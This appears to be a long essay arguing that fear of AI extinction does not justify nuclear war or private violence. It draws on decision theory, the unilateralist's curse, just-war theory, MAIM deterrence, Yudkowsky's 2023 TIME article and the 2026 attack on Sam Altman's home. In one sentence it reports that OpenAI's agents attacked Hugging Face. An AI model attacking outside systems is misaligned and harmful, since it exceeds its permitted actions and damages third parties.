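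Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory about such choices has an unattractive implication. A "reckless" theory recommends giving up any certain good, however large, for even a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. A "timid" theory sometimes rejects an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability. A theory can avoid both only by denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Ordinary expected value is reckless if there is no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be, and many theories that add up the value of lives set no such limit.

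Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless answer. Wilkinson compares donating $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain with donating it to research into a far-fetched kind of computing. The research will almost certainly fail, but it has a minuscule chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. He admits that choosing the research seems wrong to many people, including him. But people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance.

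The alternatives also have strange results. If value has an upper limit, how much good it does to help someone can depend on how close the universe already is to that limit. Beckstead and Thomas point out that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty might then add almost no value because wonderful things had happened long ago in distant galaxies.

These are strong arguments, and ignoring small probabilities isn't a satisfactory answer to them. But one of Wilkinson's replies applies poorly to nuclear war. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and can't repeat a long-shot bet until it succeeds. Wilkinson answers that many people make moral decisions, so if they all take good long shots, some will succeed. That may work for donations, but humanity could not fight enough nuclear wars for the results to average out.

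*Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a view called permissivism, which Christian Tarsney proposes as a middle ground between the two positions. On this view, neither the long shot nor the safe option has to be better, so a person can reasonably refuse to gamble.

People who fear AI need not be relying on tiny probabilities, since a 10% chance of extinction isn't tiny. The problem arises when someone admits that a war would probably not prevent extinction but says the future is so large that even a slight chance of preventing it would justify the war. If the future could contain 10¹⁶ people, raising the chance of reaching it by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives in expectation, twice the death toll of a war that kills 5 billion.

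But the war could also lower that chance. Even the most reassuring estimate of the chance that a large nuclear war would directly cause human extinction is about 1 in 100,000, ten times the one-in-a-million benefit. So the size of the future gives no argument for the war, even to someone who fully accepts Wilkinson's conclusion. Multiplying the value of the future by a billion multiplies both sides of the break-even formula by a billion, so the threshold does not change.

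### Why the best-looking option is usually overrated

Suppose someone fills in all the figures anyway, compares several policies, and finds that the war ranks first. There is a statistical reason to expect its estimate to be too favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to disappoint them, even if none of the estimates is biased. An option usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the errors in its estimate happened to favour it.

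The Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse* repeats their simplest example. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever chooses the option with that estimate expects, on average, a gain that doesn't exist.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that the person hasn't necessarily made a bad choice, only an overoptimistic one. That is right when all the estimates are about equally reliable, but when some are much less reliable than others, the choice itself suffers. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated 30 charities that were equally good on average, but made the errors in the estimates four times as large for half of them. One of these speculative charities ranked first 93% of the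 time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Picking the best of the well-understood charities saved nearly twice as many lives.

Estimates of what a nuclear war would do for the long-run future are about as speculative as estimates can be. Smith and Winkler recommend mixing a noisy estimate with what a person would have expected before making the calculation. The weight on the estimate depends on how widely the errors and the true values are spread:

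*weight = 1/(1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)*

If the errors are spread twice as widely as the true values, the weight is 0.2. Suppose a calculation finds that the war would leave the future 5 points better than doing nothing, but that before seeing it a sensible person would have expected a catastrophe of this size to leave things 10 points worse. The corrected estimate is:

*0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7*

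The figures are again only illustrative, and the correction is hard to apply. As titotal points out, nobody can observe the true values, so the spreads are guesses too, and the curse is weaker when several estimates share the same errors. The curse also applies to peaceful policies, so if a treaty looks best, its supporters are probably overrating it. But they can amend a treaty that works less well than they hoped, whereas nobody could undo a nuclear war that turned out to have cut the risk from AI by a hundredth instead of half.

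## Deciding what a ranking of outcomes permits anyone to do

Even if a large nuclear war would be a better outcome than the one someone fears, it would not follow that anyone may start one. A surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor for his organs, and one death is a better outcome than five, but almost nobody thinks the surgeon may do it.

### Five reasons not to cause the better outcome

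In *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, Ngo gives five reasons for refusing to cause a war even if it would be the better outcome. Besides moral constraints and the duty not to betray the trust that gave a leader power, he lists three:

1. **Other wars.** Endorsing this war could make wars that the person does not endorse more likely. A government that attacks to prevent a distant danger gives other governments an excuse, and some of them will use it with worse evidence.
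2. **Disputed beliefs.** Many people may deny that the war would be better.
3. **Disputed values.** Others may agree about the facts but care about different things.

Ngo describes acting alone on a disputed belief as defecting in an "epistemic prisoner's dilemma". Suppose one government thinks the greatest danger is AI, another thinks it is engineered disease, and each could attack the laboratories it fears. Each government estimates that its own attack would do 2 units of good and the other's would do 3 units of harm. If both attack, each believes the world is 1 unit worse off than if both had held back. The same reasoning applies to disputed values. Someone who would risk extinction to end suffering and someone who would risk it to prevent tyranny each have reason to prefer a rule that restrains them both.

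The reasons about other wars and about disagreement would be weaker if nearly everyone agreed about the danger, or if only one government could ever act. A moral constraint and a duty not to betray trust would still apply.

### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement creates a further problem when any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and cools the planet anyway.

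Suppose the step is in fact harmful, and each of *N* actors has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them acts is:

*1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

With 20 actors and a 5% chance of error, that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though each actor is right 95% of the time. The chance rises quickly with either number:

| Number of actors | 1% chance of error | 5% chance of error | 10% chance of error |
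|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 19% | 34% |
| 9 | 9% | 37% | 61% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so the middle row is the closest to the number that could start a nuclear war.

In the model, whoever has the most favourable estimate decides what happens and, as with the optimizer's curse, that estimate is usually too high, even though nobody is selfish or biased.

An actor who understands this should require more than a favourable estimate before acting. In one version of the model, two actors should each hold back unless their estimate is about half a standard deviation above zero, and with four actors the margin rises to one standard deviation. Actors could also pool their evidence, vote, or defer to an existing institution while continuing to argue. American biologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until participants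 at a conference the next year agreed on safety guidelines.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case that closely resembles the lesser-evil claim. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormously powerful explosion and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's own project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively.

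A good objection to all this is that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the others who had access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this point about history, though they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Whoever is right about leaks and inventions, other people can usually respond to a mistaken leak or abandon a bad invention, but they would have no similar remedy for a nuclear war.

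The 64% figure also depends on how the governments reason. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every kind of actor, and that those who allow for their own fallibility can do much better. The figure assumes that the governments' errors are independent, which they may not be. If all 20 relied on the same report, and it had a 5% chance of misleading them, the chance of action would be only 5%. But if it did mislead them, all 20 would be wrong together and nobody would be left to object.

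The curse also supports one of the better arguments made by people who fear AI. If 20 companies could each build a superintelligence, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous one to be safe, there would be a 64% chance that at least one company built a dangerous one. That is a strong reason to have rules that bind all the companies, but it gives a government no reason to start a war on its own judgement.

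### The case for firm rules

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* gives people who care about results a reason to follow firm rules, which can look irrational to them because such rules sometimes forbid the act with the best result. He argues that people evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for the good of the group, and then to use that power for themselves. So when someone feels sure that everyone would be better off with him in charge, the feeling is poor evidence, because he would probably have it whether or not it was true.

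Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". His remedy is a rule against cheating to seize power, even when it would in fact be good for the tribe. He chose this absurd-sounding wording because, if the rule said "even when it *seems* good for the tribe", people would answer that in their case it really was.

Yudkowsky then considers the standard philosophical example in which pushing one person in front of a train is certain to save five others. One answer is that no human can have the certainty the example requires. He thinks this is a bit of a dodge, and he accepts that a well-designed AI without human tendencies might be right to push. His rules are for humans, and he still judges them by the results of following them.

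This applies well to a leader who is thinking about war, since wars tend to give leaders more power. It applies less well to an adviser with nothing to gain. But an honest adviser can still be wrong, and Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *What Deontological Bars?* gives a reason for rules that covers him too. The essay's example is assassinating bad leaders, who can cause thousands of deaths. One objection is that the assassin may be wrong about what would follow. Another holds even if he is a brilliant forecaster, because far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than actually are. If everyone who felt sure acted on it, every leader would face constant attempts on their life. A stable rule therefore has to bind even the few who are right.

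Alexander finds it harder to say which acts such rules forbid. "Do only what you would want everyone to do" would require Ukraine to disband its army, since the world would be better if every country did so. "Don't be the first to break a working norm" avoids that result, but it would allow him to mislead his readers for a good cause, because plenty of people online already do. He settles on a rule against acts that would be bad if everyone did them, except where the norm has broken down so far that keeping it means losing to an enemy who doesn't. He admits that people eager to break a norm will always find some sign that it has already failed.

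Starting a nuclear war is an easier case than most of his. The norm against using nuclear weapons has held since 1945, and it would be catastrophic if every frightened government broke it.

A reply on the LessWrong forum objects that such prohibitions should depend on what the person acting believes. It argues that someone who works for a dangerous AI company but honestly believes it is harmless has made a factual mistake, and that it is confusing to accuse him of breaking a moral rule. That seems right about blame, but it would not excuse a leader who ordered a nuclear attack. He would know that he was starting a war, and his fear of AI would only explain why he thought it worthwhile.

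Private individuals are even less entitled to act on such a ranking. Ngo points out that people often accept force between states when it is widely supported, while violence by individuals is strongly taboo. He considers this taboo very important and urges others not to blur the difference between lawful force by recognised authorities and force used by someone acting alone.

### Walzer's supreme emergency

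The political philosopher Michael Walzer takes the rules of war seriously, but he thinks a government may sometimes have to break them. In his 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*, he argues that leaders must keep the rules unless catastrophe is truly imminent. He rejects both the view that they must keep the rules whatever happens and the view that a country gains more right to harm civilians the more just its cause is.

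His main example is Britain's decision to bomb German cities. After France fell in 1940, bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany, and they were too inaccurate to hit a target much smaller than a large town. Walzer hesitantly accepts the decision, because a Nazi victory would have been immeasurably evil and seemed close. He calls this a supreme emergency, and he sets strict conditions:

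- The danger must be of an unusual and horrifying kind. Ordinary military defeat is not enough.
- It must be imminent. A grave but distant danger does not qualify.
- There must be no other way to avoid it, or even a reasonable chance of another way.
- Leaders must have studied the case closely and taken the best advice, and their fear must not be hysterical or self-serving.
- The permission ends when the emergency does.

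The victims keep their rights, so leaders who override them bear guilt. By the summer of 1942, the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Britain had other ways to win. The bombing killed about 300,000 Germans, and Walzer condemns most of those killings because they came after that point.

Walzer also rejects the usual defence of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. American officials said that the bomb would kill fewer people than an invasion and more firebombing. He answers that the invasion and the firebombing were the Americans' own plans, and that they could have tried offering Japan terms short of unconditional surrender.

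In a war to stop AI, the danger would be extinction, which is certainly horrifying enough to meet the condition about severity. Someone who expects a fatal superintelligence within a year could sincerely call the danger imminent, although the evidence for such forecasts is heavily disputed. The condition about other means is much harder to meet while governments have barely tried the alternatives. Walzer's argument about Hiroshima also poses a problem for any country whose own companies are racing to build superintelligence, because it can stop them before it attacks anyone else's.

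Walzer's exemption also does not cover starting a war. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) describes it as applying to nations already fighting a just war. Walzer has a separate test for striking first, called "sufficient threat". The enemy must clearly intend harm and be actively preparing it, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. This test permits some strikes before an attack is imminent, but not preventive war.

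An AI company that hopes to cure diseases doesn't intend to injure anyone, so it doesn't meet this test. A defender of the war could fairly reply that Walzer was writing about human enemies, and that a misaligned AI might kill people whom its makers wished well. But although the danger could be real without a hostile plan, that doesn't justify killing millions of people who never threatened anyone.

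Many critics think even Walzer's narrow exemption goes too far and conflicts with his own objections to terrorism and to weighing up lives. Lund thinks the doctrine is consistent and tightly limited. Critics also point out that, in practice, leaders under pressure are likely to see supreme emergencies where there are none. But even if Walzer is right about everything, his doctrine doesn't permit a nuclear war over AI.

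### Destroying a country for a one-in-a-million chance

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström uses a thought experiment in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* to show what can happen when someone looks only at the size of the stakes. The head of the CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is. A president who multiplies small probabilities by the value of the whole future might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

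For a future of 10¹⁶ people, a one-in-a-million risk costs 10 billion lives in expectation, about 120 times Germany's population of roughly 83 million.

Häggström told the story as a warning. He found it hard to fault the abstract argument for reducing tiny risks of extinction, but he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking it literally. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism who is now a fierce critic, used the example in 2021 to argue that longtermism itself is dangerous. Torres argued that a future of that size can be used to justify almost any atrocity, and that people who believed they were building a utopia have committed many.

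One reply is that the president has miscalculated. A nuclear attack on Germany could start a wider war, wreck international cooperation or lead other states to build worse weapons. If all this raised the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, the attack would fail by the standard used to justify it. The report about the lunatic might also be false.

That is a good answer to the case as Häggström tells it, but someone can always change the story so that the attack has no side effects. Longtermists then have to add that they accept limits on what anyone may do for the future. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that calculations which seem to justify serious harm are almost never correct in practice, and that such harm is plausibly wrong even when it leads to the best outcome. In *The Precipice*, Ord warns against taking irreversible actions unilaterally.

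So the example doesn't show that future people are unimportant, and Torres is unfair to longtermists who accept such limits. But many philosophers think a moral constraint can be overridden once enough lives are at stake. If the threshold is, say, a million lives, one ten-billionth of a future with 10¹⁶ people is enough to reach it, so the constraint hardly ever applies. A longtermist who wants a constraint that holds in such cases needs either an absolute rule or something like Walzer's demands for an imminent danger and no other way out. The example meets neither demand, because the lunatic in Germany is a one-in-a-million danger and the president could look for him first.

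### Accepting a risk of war

Almost anything a government does to restrain a powerful rival carries some risk of war, including sanctions and promises to defend an ally. A rule against running any such risk would therefore forbid nearly every response to a real danger. If a war would kill 5 billion people, a one-in-a-thousand risk of it would kill 5 million on average. A measure that lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the people now alive, so it could be worth that risk. The same calculation doesn't justify starting the war, because the government would then be planning on all 5 billion deaths. A government that accepts a small risk is also still trying to avoid war, and it can back down if the danger grows.

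Threats are harder to judge because they work by deliberately creating a risk of war. The economist Thomas Schelling asked how a nuclear state can threaten a war that would destroy it too, when nobody is likely to believe it would choose to start one. His answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was a threat that leaves something to chance. The state takes a step that might lead to war through accident, panic or misunderstanding, and the shared danger puts pressure on both sides. The small Western garrisons in Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet army, but an attack on them might have begun a war that neither side could control.

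Even a small risk of war can make a threat effective. If a country would lose 1,000 units in a war and 10 by giving way, a 2% risk of war carries an expected loss of 20, so the country should give way. But the state making the threat runs the same 2% risk, and if both sides refuse to back down, the risk keeps growing. Over twenty crises with a 2% risk each, the chance of at least one war is about 33%.

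Deterrence also poses a moral puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka set out in 1978. In his example, a country can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against millions of innocent people, and the intention will almost certainly work. Forming that intention seems right, since probably nobody will get hurt. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill millions and save no one. It could therefore be right to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out, although most people believe that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. A good person might be unable to form the intention, and Kavka concluded that morality might then require good people to try to corrupt themselves.

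The theologian Paul Ramsey thought the nuclear threat was wrong even if it worked. He imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody died on the roads because every driver had found a baby tied to the front bumper. Walzer partly disagrees, because people held hostage by nuclear deterrence can lead normal lives. But he doesn't think a government can excuse the threat by saying it is bluffing, since thousands of people train to carry out the order. He considers deterrence a bad but perhaps the only practical way to cope with a permanent emergency. The American Catholic bishops reached a similar position in the 1980s. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, recalls that they gave deterrence a "strictly conditional acceptance" as a step towards disarmament.

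Anyone who argues for threatening war over AI faces Kavka's problem. Even a good argument for making the threat would not be an argument for going to war if the threat failed.

### Deterrence over AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose avoiding this with a much smaller threat. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The rivals have a motive because a superintelligence the state controlled could be used to dominate them, and one it couldn't control could kill them. Their possible responses range from spying and covert sabotage to attacks on datacentres, though *Superintelligence Strategy* considers such attacks probably unnecessary.

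They believe that this standoff already exists in rough form and could delay superintelligence without long treaty talks. To keep it stable, states would tell one another in advance how they would respond to different acts. They would also build large datacentres far from cities and allow inspections, so that rivals could tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service.

This is morally far better than threatening cities. A state that disabled some computers after a clear warning might be doing nothing wrong, so Kavka's paradox mostly disappears. The practical objections are more serious.

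A rival can't easily see what a company is training inside a datacentre, whereas a nuclear test or missile launch is hard to hide. Even OpenAI needed about a week in July 2026 to establish that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Suppose that 1 in 100 large projects is a real bid for dominance, and that spies flag 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 projects, they would flag an average of 0.9 real bids and about 5 harmless projects, so only about 15% of the alarms would be correct. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, about 90% would be correct. These figures are invented, but they show how much the plan depends on inspections, which require some of the cooperation it was meant to avoid needing.

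The unilateralist's curse also applies, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect a project to fail if even one rival considers the risk unacceptable. They might welcome that bias towards stopping dangerous projects, but it is only desirable if sabotage stays limited, and a country under attack may not know whether the attack is a warning or the start of a war. A state that thinks it is close to winning might also hide its work or hurry to finish. If governments were ready to fight over suspected datacentres, a hostile AI or a third country could try to provoke them with false evidence. The mistaken intelligence report about a Chinese ship in 2026 suggests that an error can get far before anyone checks it.

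Hendrycks and colleagues recognise many of these dangers. They say that agreeing on thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects are "wicked problems" with no lasting technical fix. They also worry that "better dead than red" reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. By contrast, they note, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for an acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test at three in a million. By that standard, a government should need very good evidence before it accepts even a 1% risk of nuclear war.

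Critics of Yudkowsky's proposed treaty, which would be backed by force, point out that if China threatened to bomb American datacentres unless the United States shut down OpenAI, the United States would almost certainly refuse, since giving in would invite more demands. Defenders answer that enforcing a treaty is different from blackmail because the rules are public and the same for everyone. That answer works for countries that have signed, but it is hard to see how the treaty powers' warning to a nuclear-armed country that never signed would differ from China's ultimatum in the example.

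### What an alarmed world could do instead

A government that would risk nuclear war over AI must already think the danger is enormous. If several major governments thought so, many peaceful measures that look unrealistic today would become possible. They could begin by halting the most dangerous work in their own countries, a step that threatens nobody. They could also spend hundreds of billions of dollars on safety research and hire far more people to do it.

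Chips offer the best means of control because they are physical objects from a few suppliers. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, and officials would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. Tamper-evident cameras could help with these checks, and satellites could look for undeclared datacentres. Chips could also report which country they were in, or stop working unless an authority renewed their permission. These measures would be imperfect and were designed mainly to stop smuggling to terrorists and small hostile states, but a group of major powers could use much the same system to check that its members were keeping to a limit on training.

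If a country refused to join, the others could cut off its supply of chips and the machines to make them, then add wider sanctions. Sanctions have a mixed record, and they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Still, President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have such weapons by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do. Treaties, inspections, alliances and pressure on suppliers probably all helped keep the number low, without a war between the great powers.

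Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would work, because armed forces want some of the abilities it would ban, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. They also think that states will break treaties that are not backed by the threat of force. This objection is strong against an agreement based on promises but weaker against one with inspections and control over chips, and their own paper explains how such checks might work.

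Bostrom and colleagues show that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a good plan, and this can affect treaties. If 20 countries all had to ratify an agreement, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would block it. An AI treaty would therefore work better if it took effect once the main chip-making and AI-developing countries had joined, and if it offered other countries benefits for joining.

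If most major governments share the alarm, they can try these options before war. If they don't, whoever starts the war is acting alone on a disputed belief. The hardest case is a government that is convinced, has stopped its own companies, and faces a nuclear-armed rival that refuses to stop. That government could still share its evidence, restrict the rival's access to chips, and offer terms that make stopping worthwhile. Those efforts might fail, but a nuclear attack would bring retaliation, and the rival's survivors would have strong reason to resume the work in secret.

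## Stating the claim in public

Someone who says nuclear war would be a lesser evil than extinction can convince listeners that he wants a war, even if he rejects every argument for acting on that belief. This happened to Yudkowsky in 2023, after he made the best-known public statement of the claim that nuclear war would be a lesser evil than extinction caused by AI.

### What Yudkowsky wrote in 2023

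In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training their most powerful systems. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and he expected everyone to die without one. Two sentences about enforcing the ban caused most of the controversy, and they contain four separate claims.

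| Yudkowsky's words | Type of statement |
|---|---|
| Be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations than of the moratorium being violated" | A ranking, but of a smaller war against a broken agreement |
| "Be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" | A threat, if governments announce it, but of a conventional strike |
| Treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange" | A ranking of nuclear war against extinction, which is the lesser-evil claim |
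| Be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" | Acceptance of a risk |

The ranking in the first row makes sense only to someone who thinks breaking the ban would probably lead to extinction. Yudkowsky wanted governments to state the last two positions openly in their diplomacy, where they would also serve as a warning to rivals. None of the four is a call to start a nuclear war, but the second commits governments to bombing another country if warnings fail, and a critic can reasonably call that starting a war of some kind.

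Someone then asked him on Twitter how many people were "allowed to die to prevent AGI", meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. He answered that enough people had to survive, close enough together, to form "a viable reproductive population" that could keep feeding itself, because humanity could then still reach the stars one day. He later deleted the tweet because he worried that some people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike.

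Taken literally, the tweet only ranks outcomes, and Parfit's argument about the last one per cent leads to much the same ranking. But the tweet answered a question about what is allowed, so giving only a minimum number of survivors sounded like permission to kill everyone else. Yudkowsky could have said that the ranking gave nobody permission to kill, and separately said which outcome he thought was worse.

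Vice did not mention the tweet in its report, so its headline about preferring nuclear war rested on the TIME article alone. Below the headline, Vice went further, telling readers that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten uncooperative countries with nuclear attack and was willing to kill potentially billions of people. He had not proposed that threat, and describing him as willing to kill billions comes close to saying he called for war.

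Vice also raised the serious objection that war would certainly follow if China or the United States bombed a datacentre in the other's territory. If that is right, "some risk" badly understates the danger, and willingness to bomb the datacentre is hard to distinguish from willingness to start the war. Clearer wording would not have settled this dispute, because Yudkowsky and Vice disagreed about what would happen.

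In his clarification, Yudkowsky said he had not suggested nuclear strikes on anyone. He meant that the allies should be willing to destroy the datacentre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He wanted them to announce this well in advance because he thought both world wars began when countries had left it unclear what they would fight over.

He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that striking a country outside the treaty would be extraordinary. He cited one precedent, Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. The precedent is limited because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and historians still argue about whether the attack slowed Iraq's weapons programme or encouraged it. He also said he did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

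He describes his own article accurately. But he could have included the most important fact in that description, that the other country would use nuclear weapons first, in a single clause of the original.

### Two ways of reading a ranking

Ngo wrote *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* soon after this episode. He attributes such misunderstandings to a difference between two habits of reading, using the writer Chris Leong's definitions.

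People who follow decoupling norms consider a claim apart from what it might imply. When told that one outcome is worse than another, they ask only whether that is true, and they think it sloppy or evasive to bring up the implications. Philosophers who rank outcomes read claims this way, and so do many users of LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place.

People who follow contextualising norms expect a speaker to address the obvious implications of a claim. If the speaker doesn't, they may assume the speaker accepts those implications or is hiding them. Ngo thinks most policy debate works like this. A listener who follows these norms can hear "extinction would be worse than war" as general support for causing a war.

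Ngo sees some merit in the second habit because isolated claims are easy to abuse. A speaker can create a stereotype by repeating true statements about unusual members of a group. Speakers can also force opponents to argue about a loaded hypothetical, then say they were just asking questions. In politics, people who publicly rank horrors usually want something, so a suspicious listener will often be right.

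He adds, however, that debate about foreign policy is in some ways more like a philosophy seminar, because people can openly discuss widely supported uses of force between states. That may be why Yudkowsky thought he could mention airstrikes in a magazine, and why some specialists in deterrence might have found the passage ordinary.

Readers of Ngo's post disagreed about whether Yudkowsky could have avoided the misreading. One commenter thought that contextualising is not really a norm. On this view, most people can't hold two claims and the relationship between them in mind at once, so they turn "X would imply Y" into "X and Y", and readers who didn't already understand deterrence replaced a complicated sentence with a simpler and crazier one. The commenter accepted that adding a short lecture on international relations would have helped here, but thought that people who work on AI safety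 would lose the ability to discuss the problem if they habitually simplified everything.

Another commenter replied that easy changes would have been enough. The commenter argued that "run some risk" is vague, and that most smart people who spent five minutes looking for the article's most dangerous sentence would have picked the one about nuclear exchange. A third pointed out that the sentence never mentions deterrence, so Yudkowsky's defenders were supplying their own context, just as his critics were.

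Others thought plain disagreement mattered more than the reading habits. Someone who doesn't believe that AI will kill everyone may see no point in imagining a world where it will, and will object to the policy however carefully the author words it.

The second commenter has the better case on the narrow question. Yudkowsky's clarification shows that he could say what he meant in words that are hard to misread. Some LessWrong readers seem to have misread him too, although they are supposed to be good at considering claims in isolation. But better wording would not have prevented every misreading, since Vice quoted the disputed sentence in full and still reported a nuclear threat.

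### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A gate caught fire, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas soon afterwards at OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. The case changed the debate about how people should talk about extinction, although it had nothing to do with nuclear war.

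Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that, according to court filings, the defendant's writings described AI as a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". His lawyer says he had publicly supported peaceful ways of dealing with that danger. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that listed AI executives.

The FBI and the defense describe the attack very differently. WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026) quotes an FBI official calling it "planned, targeted and extremely serious" and the public defender, who blamed a mental health crisis, calling it a "property crime, at best". The suspect's parents said he had recently developed mental health problems and they had been trying to get him treatment.

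In May he pleaded not guilty in state court to charges including attempted murder and attempted arson. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces two federal charges with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. In June, police were trying to identify a woman who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

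ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covers a hearing on 8 July. The court heard that the accused man had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was being treated, but that the defence was not asking for diversion at that stage. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial. As of July no court had decided whether he was guilty, so anyone citing the case should check for later rulings.

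People who fear extinction by AI quickly condemned the attack. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will likely kill everyone, wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that such violence would be immoral even if it worked. He reports that PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, condemned the attack unequivocally. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that no disagreement with Altman or OpenAI could justify it. Mowshowitz also links to a statement by Yudkowsky, who has argued against violence many times.

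PauseAI had a more direct reason to respond, because the suspect had posted 34 messages on its online chat server. According to Mowshowitz, none of them explicitly called for violence, and the suspect had no formal role in the organisation.

### The argument over rhetoric

Critics say that talk of certain extinction makes violence seem reasonable. Most people think that someone may use force to stop a murder when nothing else will work. A frightened listener who hears that a few named executives are about to kill everyone, and that governments are doing nothing, may conclude that force against those executives is justified. Adding that violence is wrong may not help much, because a listener who accepts everything else can decide that the speaker is merely being cautious. A speaker who has also said that billions of deaths would be acceptable to prevent extinction has made one more death seem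 minor.

The first reply is that people who want a treaty are asking for lawful action by states. Someone can support prison for drunk drivers, which also involves force, without supporting attacks on them by other motorists. Ngo similarly distinguishes force by recognised authorities from force by someone acting alone, and Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in the title of his 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

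This is a good answer to the charge that his proposal licenses private violence, but a weaker description of the proposal itself. The UN Charter generally allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, so an airstrike on a country that never signed the treaty would not clearly be lawful. Defenders can still say that governments would be acting under public rules, after a warning, and could negotiate first, none of which is true of a man with a list of executives.

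The second reply is that people must be free to give a sincere warning even if someone might misuse it. An engineer who thinks a dam is about to fail should tell the people living below it, even though one of them might attack the dam's owner. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reports that Altman wrote after the attack that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". He also suggested that a critical profile in *The New Yorker* might have contributed to the attack. If the risk of contributing to violence were a reason to keep quiet, it would apply to ordinary journalism as well as to forecasts of doom.

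The dam engineer's duty to report the danger does not include calling the owner a murderer. Mowshowitz wants people to stop saying several things even if they believe them, including that AI developers are "murderers" or "evil", that the companies brought an attack on themselves, and that violence is the inevitable result of not stopping them. This seems about right. A forecast of extinction gives the public information about a risk and a reason to change the law. Calling a particular person a child murderer adds nothing to the forecast and gives an unstable listener a target.

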